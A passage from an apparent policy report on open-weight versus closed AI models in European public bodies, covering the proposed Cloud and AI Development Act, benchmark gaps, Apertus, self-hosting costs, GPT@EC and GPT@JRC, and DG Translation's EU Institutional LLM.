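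CADA would legally require member states to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services that public bodies use, and to decide which level of protection each activity needs. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four levels. Level 1 requires infrastructure located in the EU. Level 2 adds demonstrated independence from third countries, and level 3 adds criteria for European ownership, control and staff. Level 4 requires full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference.

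Level 1 would not have helped in June, because an American company with servers in Frankfurt still has to obey an American order. Levels 2 and above are meant to address that problem. None of the four descriptions mentions open weights, so a closed European model on a European cloud could presumably do as well as an open one.

| Measure | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the sovereignty risks of public cloud services | CADA | Required of member states |
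| Consider "Union added value", such as European design or research, when buying cloud and AI services | CADA | Required or encouraged; lawyers differ |
| Use several suppliers to avoid lock-in | CADA | Encouraged |
| Share data-centre and cloud capacity between public bodies | CADA | Voluntary |
| Write tenders that are friendlier to open source | Open Source Strategy | Guidance |

Two American law firms' publications disagree about added value. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) says authorities would have to consider it alongside price. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) lists it among the things public bodies "would be encouraged" to do. The practical difference may be small, because an authority can consider a criterion and give it little weight.

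Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that a "EuroCloud Federation" would let EU institutions and national bodies offer each other spare capacity. This could be the most useful part of the proposal for small public bodies that want to host a model. A town could then use a model on another public body's servers without hiring its own staff to run servers overnight.

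The proposal is not yet law. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that the European Parliament had presented a report on it. A week later, EPRS still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, and either can change it. EPRS adds that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

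### Exceptions that become the rule

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published by Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) conclude that the proposal is more "likely to preserve the status quo" than to help public buyers build up an open European alternative. They object that it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of information security. They also argue that its legal test of whether an activity contributes to "the preservation of public order" effectively excludes public-sector activities that ought to count.

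This criticism is persuasive for AI, because a test applied to one activity at a time could miss risks that build up across offices. An assistant that drafts routine letters has little effect on public order in any single office. But if every office in a country uses the same foreign assistant, losing it would disrupt the whole administration.

Policies that prefer open source can fail in a similar way. They usually let a department choose a closed product that better suits its needs. A department that already uses one company's office software can define its needs as compatibility with that software, which only the same company can then provide. Each exception looks reasonable, but together they can leave the policy with little effect.

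Computer Weekly's *Europe’s sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) gives some support to this complaint. It reports an estimate by SUSE, a German open-source software company, that about 95 per cent of the German army's tenders go to US suppliers. SUSE would like to win more of those contracts, and its figure doesn't show whether exceptions are to blame, since American products may have been better or cheaper. But it suggests that buying habits are far from official ambitions. The article also reports that the EU's procurement directive was expected to include a preference for open source, and that practitioners were watching whether lobbying would weaken the text.

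The wording of the exceptions may matter more than the preference itself. Guidance on publishing code from Britain's Government Digital Service requires a department to give specific reasons and an end date for any exception. A purchasing rule could do the same, and also require the department to publish those reasons and its plan for leaving the supplier. Outsiders could then count the exceptions and judge whether the policy still had any effect. But NHS England's withdrawal of its code suggests that even a well-written rule needs someone with the power to enforce it.

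## Quality and accessibility of open models

A department that asks for an exception to buy a closed model usually argues that the open alternatives are not good enough. This can be true for one kind of quality but not another. General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of task. Fit to a task is how well it does one job, such as translating residence papers from Italian into German. Reliability is whether the service built on the model is available every day, runs at a reasonable speed, and behaves as it did last week.

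Advocates say that openness improves all three, but the routes differ.

| Kind of quality | How openness could improve it | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Outsiders report weaknesses and the developer corrects them in the next version; other developers reuse its methods | Public scrutiny, and a developer with the money to train again |
| Fit to a task | Users train the model further or connect it to their own documents | The weights, a licence that allows changes, and one competent team |
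| Reliability | Users keep a fixed version and can move it to another host | The right to run the model anywhere, and staff to look after it |

Public scrutiny matters mainly for general capability, and there is little evidence that it makes much difference even there. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of Apertus, the fully documented Swiss model, used feedback on their first release to improve version 1.5. But companies with closed models also collect feedback, often from far more users. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that well-funded private companies originally trained all of the strongest and most-used open models of the time. Funding probably explains more of those models' ability than openness does.

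An organisation can adapt an open model to a task without needing anyone else to inspect it first, as AI Singapore did when it adapted Apertus to several Southeast Asian languages. For most public bodies, the argument that open models are better therefore rests on the freedom to adapt and run them.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. He then looks for the first day a closed model with at least that score was publicly available.

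On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels sooner.

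Open models' lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On their release dates, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. These figures are hard to reconcile with the European Commission's description of open models as quickly closing the gap. Open models have kept up with a fast-moving frontier, which is an achievement, but they haven't steadily gained on it.

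Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, put the average at four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what users notice when they give a model unfamiliar work.

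A newer comparison, from 4 December, is less favorable to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, a separate Artificial Analysis measure (EconoTimes, 2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had scored 55 six weeks earlier, only three points behind the leader. New closed models probably account for much of the change, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

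### What the gap means for office work

A three-month lag behind closed models matters less to an office than it might seem. A ministry that takes six months to test and approve a model will be using one that is at least six months old, whether it is open or closed.

Benchmarks also concentrate on difficult problems, because easy ones no longer separate the best models. Several generations of open models have probably been able to do simpler tasks, such as summarising a two-page letter. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes a market in which a task becomes far cheaper once a freely licensed open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. An office with routine work can mostly ignore the gap between open and closed models, but a team that wants an agent to carry out a long investigation by itself will probably notice it.

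A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good routine work. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of leading systems "jagged" because these systems answer expert-level questions but can fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error during a long task. General benchmarks also rarely test what an office cares about, such as whether a model follows the official template, cites the regulation now in force, and flags when the file doesn't contain the answer.

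Model size is a bigger difficulty for many public bodies. The open-weight model with the three-month lag has 2.8 trillion weights, as 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree. Few public bodies could run it. The models that fit on a department's own server are smaller and generally further behind, so headline comparisons of open and closed models overstate the quality of the open models a department could run itself.

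### A comparison in Zurich

The Zurich digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It searches for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. This method adapts a general model to a local task without changing its weights.

Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* compares two versions of Apertus with two closed OpenAI models on 20 questions. An automated system scored each answer from 1 (wrong, or a refusal) to 6 (excellent). Scores above 2 counted as acceptable and scores above 3 as good. Liip also measured faithfulness, or how fully the documents supported each answer.

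| Model | Acceptable answers | Good answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.60 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.80 |

Apertus 1.5, the open model, did not perform as well as the closed models. It gave more good answers than its predecessor but fewer acceptable ones, because it refused more often when it might otherwise have given a borderline answer. Refusals were scored as badly as wrong answers, although a resident asking about a tax deadline would much rather get a refusal than a wrong date.

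With only 20 questions, a difference of four good answers could easily be luck. The gap in faithfulness is more worrying because Liip considers faithfulness its most important criterion, although it also found a quirk in the measurement that lowered Luna's score. Some of the fault may lie with the surrounding software, which Josef Kruckenberg of Liip says still needs adjusting to suit Apertus (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). For example, one answer about Zurich's population was inaccurate partly because the search had missed the latest figure.

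The comparison appears to have used retrieval alone, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning might have achieved. It also covers only one family of open models, and others may do better.

Apertus seems to do better at translation. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the canton of Ticino is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to a fine-tuned version of the model. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, told Ibrahim that it often prefers the model to others for Switzerland's four national languages and for sensitive documents. This is weaker evidence than Liip's small comparison, because Artificialy relies on internal tests and sells AI services. The preference is still plausible, since the developers invested heavily in languages.

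### What full openness costs and gains

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the open model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. In July 2026 they released version 1.5 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They publish the weights, the training data and the training methods. They also try to respect the wishes of data owners who don't want their material used for AI, even if the owners object after developers have collected it.

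Apertus is less capable than many of its rivals. Ibrahim reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model was well behind open-weight models of similar size on the developers' own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports that the new version performs about as well as other models of its size. Artificialy agrees that it has improved a lot but still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at agent tasks.

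It is hard to tell how much of this is due to openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that truly open developers probably can't use some data, and that this reduces a model's abilities. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy also thinks the data restrictions can reduce quality, but only slightly.

Apertus may also lag because it had less money. Training it took more than 4,000 Nvidia chips several months and over a million Swiss francs' worth of electricity, according to *Compliant by design* from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), which adds that competitors have invested disproportionately more. A closed model built on the Swiss budget might have lagged too. To separate the effect of funding from that of the data restrictions, somebody would have to train two models with the same computing power, one on the permitted data and one on everything available. Without such an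 experiment, we can't tell from the Apertus results how much openness reduces quality in general.

In return, outsiders can examine what the model learned from. According to heise online's *Apertus tested*, most of the original training data came from published collections such as FineWeb and StarCoder. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because its researchers needed to know exactly which data it was trained on. EPFL uses it as one basis for Meditron FO, a framework for building fully open medical models. Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) describes the framework as a way to make medical AI more transparent and traceable. A hospital could, for instance, check whether the exam questions used to test such a model were already in its training data, in which case a good score would be little evidence of medical ability.

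Even Apertus is unevenly documented. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires, giving it a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on public datasets got full marks, but the section on scraped data got about 2 per cent for transparency because the developers said they had used crawlers (programs that collect web pages) but did not explain how. Researchers can still study the data itself, but someone who only wants to know whether the developers used their website needs a clear summary more than access to trillions of words.

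Publishing the data also requires ongoing maintenance. The developers update their filters when people ask them to delete personal data, and include the changes in new weights, which they plan to release at least twice a year. They strongly advise users to download new weights every six months. A public body therefore has to either download and test new weights twice a year or keep running a model trained on data that people have asked to have removed.

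Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the job. An office translating confidential papers into Romansh gives up little by using Apertus, but a team that needs a coding agent gives up a lot. Imanol Schlag, one of Apertus's developers, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### Smaller European languages

Language models learn mostly from text on the web, and far more of it is in English than in Latvian or Maltese. A large company also has less commercial reason to improve its model in a language with two million speakers than in one with several hundred million. Open weights help because speakers of a small language can improve a model themselves.

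The Latvian company Tilde released TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters, in September 2025. According to the European Commission, training it took two million hours of processor time on the public supercomputer LUMI. Researchers from several countries built another model, EuroLLM, which Science Business reports was on a par with Google's and Meta's open models in European languages. Because the comparison was with open models, it doesn't show that a Greek or Estonian office would get better answers from EuroLLM than from the best closed model.

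The number of languages a developer lists is a poor guide to quality. The training data for Apertus includes more than 1,800 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English. Ibrahim cites estimates of about 10 per cent non-English text for other current models. Even so, many of the 1,800 languages must have contributed very little text.

OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the EU-funded project trained its model on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, of which 80 per cent were English, mathematics and code. If the other 34 languages had shared the remaining 2 trillion tokens equally, each would have had about 60 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The smallest presumably had much less. The developers acknowledge that Prelude is strongest in languages with plenty of data, and they warn users not to mistake fluency for accuracy. That warning matters most in a small language,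 where an office may have few people able to check the answers. Prelude is also a base model with no training in conversation or refusals, so it needs further training before a public service can use it.

### The EUROPA consortium

The largest European attempt to address this has not yet produced a model. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026). The competition asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The consortium plans about 500 billion and expects to release the model in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation are also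 taking part.

Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion weights, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year.

The Commission associates 400 billion weights with the world's most advanced systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already seven times that size. Size alone doesn't determine quality, but EUROPA will have to compete in 2027 with whatever American and Chinese developers have released by then. A model a year behind could still be useful to European offices if it handled Maltese and Irish well, and the consortium might do better to aim for that than for the top score on an English-language benchmark.

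The Commission's announcement doesn't mention the training data. If the consortium publishes only the weights, the model will be less auditable than Apertus. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has named two other obstacles: the need for more investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to use European systems.

### Who can use a free model

Accessibility refers to who can obtain, afford, run and adapt a model. Open models are usually easy to obtain. To download Apertus 1.5, for example, users only have to share an email address and username and accept a usage policy.

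Running a model is harder, and the difficulty depends heavily on the model's size. The table assumes two bytes of memory per weight. Compact formats can reduce this to about half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Who could realistically run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, small version | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | An office with one good graphics card |
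| Apertus 1.5, large version | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | A department with a specialised server |
| EUROPA's planned model | About 500 billion | 1,000 gigabytes | A shared public data centre |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 gigabytes | A cloud company or a very well-equipped public body |

The most capable open models are therefore the least accessible in this sense. The Swiss developers have also made Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models that demonstrate ways of compressing a larger one.

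Adapting a model takes people with the right skills. Through freedom-of-information requests, which Quinn summarises, the Social Market Foundation found that Britain's Home Office was developing or using open-source AI, while the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office had no current or planned uses, even though all four can download the same files.

Use is also concentrated on a few companies' models. Tan and colleagues report that in late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, while the fully open OLMo 2 7B had about 29,000. Apertus passed 4 million downloads in its first year, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that he knew of only about 70 external deployments.

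### Self-hosting or paying per use

According to Quinn, the Social Market Foundation expects that running open models directly could eliminate costly service charges. Whether this saves money depends on how much an organisation uses the model.

Suppose a typical office request contains 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text, and the answer contains 500. On 23 October 2026, Willison reported, Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. One request to Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore cost

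2,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 500 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.009

and the same request to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $0.018.

The alternative is a server with four processors, the number the Apertus developers use in their example set-up for their large model. The rental price, staff cost and speed below are assumed round numbers.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Four processors rented at $3 an hour each, day and night | $105,120 |
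| Staff | One full-time post, including overheads | $100,000 |
| Capacity | Three requests a second, 8 hours a day, 220 days a year | 19 million requests |

The break-even point is the yearly cost divided by the price per request. Against Claude Opus 5.5, it is $205,120 ÷ $0.018, or about 11.4 million requests a year. Reaching that volume would take about 2,600 employees each making 20 requests a day, and would keep the server 60 per cent busy during office hours. At 50 per cent utilisation, each request would cost about 2.2 cents, more than either company charges.

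One server with one member of staff never breaks even against Kimi K3.1 Pro, because breaking even would take more requests than the server can handle. A second server spreads the staff cost over more requests.

| Staff | Break-even against Claude Opus 5.5 | Break-even against Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff absorb the work | 5.8 million requests (1,300 employees) | 11.7 million (2,700 employees) |
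| One full-time post | 11.4 million (2,600 employees) | 34.5 million on two servers (7,800 employees) |
| Two posts, to cover holidays and illness | 17 million (3,900 employees) | 69 million on four servers (15,700 employees) |

The calculation makes self-hosting look more economical than it is. A server with four processors can run Apertus, but not a model as capable as the two Apertus is compared with. Paying per use for a model of Apertus's size would probably cost less than paying for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would raise the break-even point further. The figures also exclude the cost of connecting the model to the office's documents and testing it.

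Falling prices are another risk for a council tied to a fixed rental contract. The European Commission reports that the cost of running models fell by more than 99 per cent in two years. If the price per request halved during the contract, the council would need twice as many requests to break even.

An organisation can make self-hosting more economical by giving an idle server work at night, such as translating an archive. A large ministry that keeps its machines busy might well save money by self-hosting, but a small town almost certainly would not. The town should self-host only if keeping its data on its own machines is worth the extra cost.

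### Why free weights do not mean a free service

Tan and colleagues describe model weights on their own as "inert". Someone must provide processors, train the model for its task, connect it to documents and tools, keep it running and replace it when it becomes outdated. They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers can't find anything without hiring a guide.

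Tan and colleagues propose public funding for running and adapting models as well as for training them. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which promotes this idea, but the argument fits the costs above. Most of the expense of self-hosting is fixed, so towns that share a server each pay much less. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the objection that public technology projects are often slow and badly managed. They reply that some public institutions are well run, which is true but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

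A town can also pay someone else to host an open-weight model. Public AI, for example, offers Apertus 1.5 through an online service (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Any company or public body may offer the same model if the model's licence allows, so hosts have to compete on price and quality, and a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts without changing models. A small organisation gets much of the practical benefit of openness without its own server, but its questions and documents go to the host's machines.

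## Open models in the European Union's institutions

The European Commission runs open models on its own servers and also buys access to closed ones. Unlike a small town, it has enough staff to spread the cost of the servers across many users. Its translation department has also retrained an open-weight model on EU documents. This experience is good evidence about keeping sensitive data in-house and adapting a model to a job, but much weaker evidence about public scrutiny, because outsiders have learned about these systems mostly from privacy notices and document requests.

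### GPT@EC and where its prompts go

The European Commission launched GPT@EC, its internal assistant, in October 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *European Commission launches own generative AI bot with data security in mind* that employees choose a model for each task based on the model's strengths and the sensitivity of the information. In its launch announcement, the Commission listed "open source and sovereign models" among the options and said that staff could work on internal information without sharing it with external parties (European Commission, 2024).

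That assurance is strictly true only of models on the Commission's own servers. According to a May 2026 privacy notice from the EU's data protection supervisor, whose staff also use the tool, some models run on Commission servers and others in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud (EDPS, 2026). If an employee picks a cloud model, the supplier's machines receive the prompt and process it in memory without storing it. The contract forbids the supplier to look at prompts or answers. The Commission therefore relies on the supplier's promise when staff use cloud models, and can rely on its own security only for the models it hosts.

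Cloud suppliers often scan conversations for abuse, but GPT@EC's cloud models run with that monitoring disabled. The Commission uses a scanner on its own machines to check every prompt and answer, for both open and closed models.

Officials can mark a chat "sensitive non-classified", a label for information that needs protection but falls below the EU's formal secrecy grades. GPT@EC never saves these chats in the user's history, but it keeps audit logs for a year with every prompt and answer in encrypted form. The notice lists no exception for sensitive chats.

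The spread of GPT@EC, the Commission's AI platform, is a poor measure of how far EU bodies have adopted open models, because a body can use the platform with only a closed model. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, began a pilot of GPT@EC in late 2025 with a single model, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. The Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) describes this as use of "in-house LLMs", although GPT-4o runs in Microsoft's cloud. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, also uses GPT@EC.

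It is also hard to tell which of the current models are open. The EDPS notice lists OpenAI and Mistral as suppliers but does not list their models, and Mistral offers both closed and open-weight models.

### Sensitive data in GPT@JRC

The Commission had already tried a platform combining open and commercial models in its Joint Research Centre (JRC), which provides scientific advice for EU policy. The JRC started GPT@JRC in mid-2023 as a prototype for its own staff, then opened it to other departments and institutions. *The Proof Is in the Eating* (De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the JRC ran open-source and open-weight models on its own graphics processors, while commercial models ran in European data centres under contracts that prohibited the suppliers from storing or reusing the data.

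The JRC never allowed sensitive non-classified information into the cloud. All its commercial models ran there, so staff could use only open models on such information. The JRC considered permission to process it a key requirement because this let staff explore some uses that they otherwise could not have.

The JRC could download capable models and use them on sensitive files without negotiating with a supplier, which is probably the clearest security benefit of open models in the EU institutions. A closed model on the same servers would also have met the rule, if a supplier had agreed to install one.

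The JRC also designed the system so that it could replace any model without rebuilding the rest. This design reduces lock-in to both open and closed models.

### What the staff studies measured

By November 2024, 12,314 people had applied to use GPT@JRC. The registration form asked about their role, their experience with AI and how they intended to use the service. De Longueville and colleagues sorted the intended uses into seven categories, including improving text, learning, help with programming and reviewing scientific literature. They also report that 134 of the 284 projects that applied to connect GPT@JRC to other software were using the connection, and that about 80 per cent of the planned uses involved analysing text or data in bulk.

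These figures show strong demand, but they record what people hoped to do before they had access. In April 2024, the JRC also surveyed users about their experience and received 560 valid replies, a response rate of 10.2 per cent. It decided not to publish the results because such a low rate could introduce serious bias, so the study does not measure whether the tool improved anyone's work.

The study includes one small, incidental test of open models. The researchers used Llama 3 and a modified version of Mistral 7B to sort the registration answers into categories. After checking the results by hand, they corrected 362 entries, or 6.6 per cent, and kept Llama 3's classification as the more accurate. These figures imply a total of about 5,500 entries, fewer than half of all registrations. That error rate is tolerable for counting broad categories, but the checks may have missed some mistakes,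 and the researchers did not run a closed model on the same answers for comparison.

A second JRC study, *Workplace Adoption of In-House GenAI Tools* (Fernandez Machado, Amaral-Garcia and Duch Brown, 2025), found more positive results. Users of GPT@JRC reported gains in productivity and in the quality of their work, though the time they saved depended heavily on how well they wrote their prompts. Older users may have benefited less, and inconsistent content was one of the main problems. These findings reflect users' own impressions of the platform as a whole.

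Neither study reports separate results for open and closed models. If an employee saved an hour a week, the cause could be Llama, an OpenAI model or the convenience of having an approved tool. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the quality of open models, but they do provide some about accessibility, since thousands of people gained access to these models without needing technical skill.

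In September 2025 the journalist Pieter Haeck asked the Commission for staff guidelines, usage statistics and contracts relating to GPT@EC. The public record of his request, *GPT@EC* (Haeck, 2025), shows that the Commission sent a user manual, training slides, procurement papers and a presentation of a 2025 staff survey on AI. Such a survey can show whether staff like their tools, but it helps with the question of openness only if staff were asked which model they used.

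A better measure would be the share of prompts staff send to each model. The Commission should be able to calculate this, because GPT@EC records the model used in every interaction and counts tokens for billing. In June 2026, Zorloni (2026) asked for a list of the available models, usage indicators and any incident reports. The Commission's reply included contracts, order forms and guidance on research conduct. Neither request is known to have led to a correction in GPT@EC.

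### The EU Institutional LLM

The Commission's Directorate-General for Translation (DG Translation) has adapted a model as well as hosting one. It wanted a model that could handle all 24 official EU languages and the vocabulary of EU law. Its initial complaint was that training data contained too little text in many of these languages. According to the Commission, Latvian makes up 0.09 per cent of the text in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use, while Irish makes up 0.07 per cent and Maltese 0.03 per cent. The 12 least-represented official languages together make up 2.4 per cent.

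The EU has an unusually good source of training text in Euramis, a database of legislation, administrative documents and policy texts that its professional translators have produced over many years. Euramis supplied at least 1 billion tokens for each of the less common languages. That would be very little for training a model from scratch, so DG Translation started from Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B.

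DG Translation used continued pre-training, which resumes a model's general training on new text, whereas fine-tuning typically teaches a narrower skill. The project received 50,000 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna for the year from July 2024, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. Each node has four graphics processors, so the grant came to about 200,000 processor hours. Tilde used ten times as many to train TildeOpen from scratch. The comparison is rough, because the two supercomputers have different processors and DG Translation also used other machines, but it shows why a public body might prefer to build on an existing model.

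On 16 July 2026, DG Translation released the result as the EU Institutional LLM, in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Slator (2026), a publication on the translation industry, reports that the model already powers eSummary, the Commission's service for summarising documents in many languages, and that it beat the original Mixtral in every language tested on a benchmark made from EU institutional texts.

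The project is a good example of what advocates of openness promise. DG Translation, an outsider, identified a weakness in Mistral's model, had the data to address it and did so without needing the company's cooperation.

It is also the closest example in the EU institutions to a documented correction, though it came from DG Translation's effort to adapt the model for its own services, not from public scrutiny.

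### What a gain over Mixtral proves

Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B on 9 December 2023, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*, so the base model was 31 months old when DG Translation released its version. Language models improved so much in that time that an office choosing one in 2026 would not normally consider the original Mixtral. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that the new model is a good choice.

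The test also favoured the new model, because DG Translation both trained and tested it on EU institutional texts. Some improvement was almost inevitable, and if any test passages also appeared in Euramis, the score would exaggerate the gain. The test is still a reasonable check that the training worked, and its texts resemble the documents that eSummary handles. But it does not measure whether the model became worse at anything else, which can happen when developers train a model further on one kind of text.

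Two newer models would be harder to beat. EuroLLM-22B, an EU-funded model from December 2025, covers all 24 official EU languages and has the same Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. It has 22 billion weights, less than half of Mixtral's roughly 47 billion, so it needs a smaller server. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 that month under the same licence, according to the Index's *Mistral Large 3*. It has 675 billion weights, too many for most departments to run.

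| Comparison on the same tasks | What it would tell an EU office |
|---|---|
| EU Institutional LLM and the original Mixtral | Whether training on Euramis improved this particular base model |
| EU Institutional LLM and EuroLLM-22B | Which of two European models of manageable size to install |
| EU Institutional LLM and a current closed model | How much quality the office gives up by hosting its own |
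| A newer open-weight model with and without Euramis training | Whether the EU's translations still add anything to a better base |

The reported gain comes from the first comparison. DG Translation also describes its model as "a better option for EU topics", but that claim would need support from at least the second and third. The fourth may matter most for future spending, because if a newer base model already produces good Latvian, the Euramis data might add only a little terminology, which the office could supply through a search tool at much lower cost.

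### An open licence with a restricted download

Slator reports that DG Translation gives access to the EU Institutional LLM only to legal entities based in the EU, although its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who receives the model use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. A Swiss university or a British security researcher therefore cannot get it from the official source, and presumably a private individual in Lisbon cannot either.

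The EU Institutional LLM falls between an open-weight model and a closed one. Not everybody may download it, but thousands of European companies, universities and public bodies qualify. The licence also undermines the restriction, because a Dutch company that downloads the model may lawfully publish a copy for the rest of the world unless the terms of access prohibit this.

The restriction probably limits scrutiny more than it limits misuse. The model builds on weights that anyone has been able to download since 2023, and a model that specialises in translating EU law adds little to what a criminal could already do. But many of the people best placed to find its faults work outside the EU, including researchers at the University of Edinburgh, which helped to build EuroLLM-22B. The Commission funded EuroLLM-22B too, and that model is a more open alternative to the Commission's own because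 it is freely available to researchers anywhere.

The restriction is also in tension with the Commission's aims. Slides from March 2026 published by ECSPM (2026), a civil-society platform on multilingualism, list contributing to the EU's AI ecosystem and "setting an example for the public sector" among the reasons for the project. The EU Open Source Strategy likewise calls for administrations to contribute to open projects as well as use them. A town council in the EU can obtain and adapt the model, which makes it more accessible, but the council can't count on researchers worldwide to check it.

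The provenance of the training data is also a difficulty. The European Commission says that the Euramis data, which DG Translation added, is carefully curated and free of copyright infringements. This assurance does not cover the undisclosed data that Mistral used to train Mixtral.

### EU MMLU

After releasing the model, DG Translation announced a test that outsiders can use to check it and competing models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to biology. Developers often machine-translate it into other languages. If a clumsy translation makes a question nonsensical, a model may get it wrong and appear worse at Estonian, for example, than it is.

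For EU MMLU, professional translators and students on European master's courses translated the questions without starting from an AI draft. They revised one another's work, and DG Translation's language units advised on terminology. The first release has more than 1,000 questions and lists 16 official languages, with the other eight to follow. Anyone inside or outside the EU may download, reuse and adapt the test, which makes it more open than the model in this respect.

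EU MMLU should be good at showing whether a model answers as accurately in Slovenian as in French. The smallest difference it can detect depends on the number of questions in each language. If a model scores 70 per cent on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If those questions are split among 16 languages, each language has about 60, and the margin for each grows to about 11 points.

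The test is a weaker guide to how well a model would do the work of EU offices. A model can choose the right answer from a list and still write poor Slovenian, misreport a regulation in a summary or invent a deadline. The original English questions have also been public since 2020, so many models have probably been trained on them, which could inflate their scores even on the translations. A more useful test for eSummary would have officials compare several models' summaries of the same documents without knowing which model wrote each one.

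### The European Parliament

The Parliament has its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub, which combines open-weight models on local machines with closed models from outside suppliers. It is unclear how far the rollout has gone. The design offers the same potential security benefit as GPT@JRC if sensitive documents go only to the local models. Data on how often staff chose the open models when both kinds were available, and how well each performed, would provide evidence about quality if the Parliament reported it.

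Outsiders have learned more about an earlier Parliament project that used a closed model. The Parliament built an assistant on Anthropic's Claude, accessed through Amazon's cloud, to answer questions about its historical archives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, examined the Parliament's documents on the project. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* reports that the Parliament tried only Claude and Amazon's Titan, using 30 questions in French, and did not assess alternatives to language models. In one answer, Claude named Robert Schuman as the first president of the European Commission instead of Walter Hallstein.

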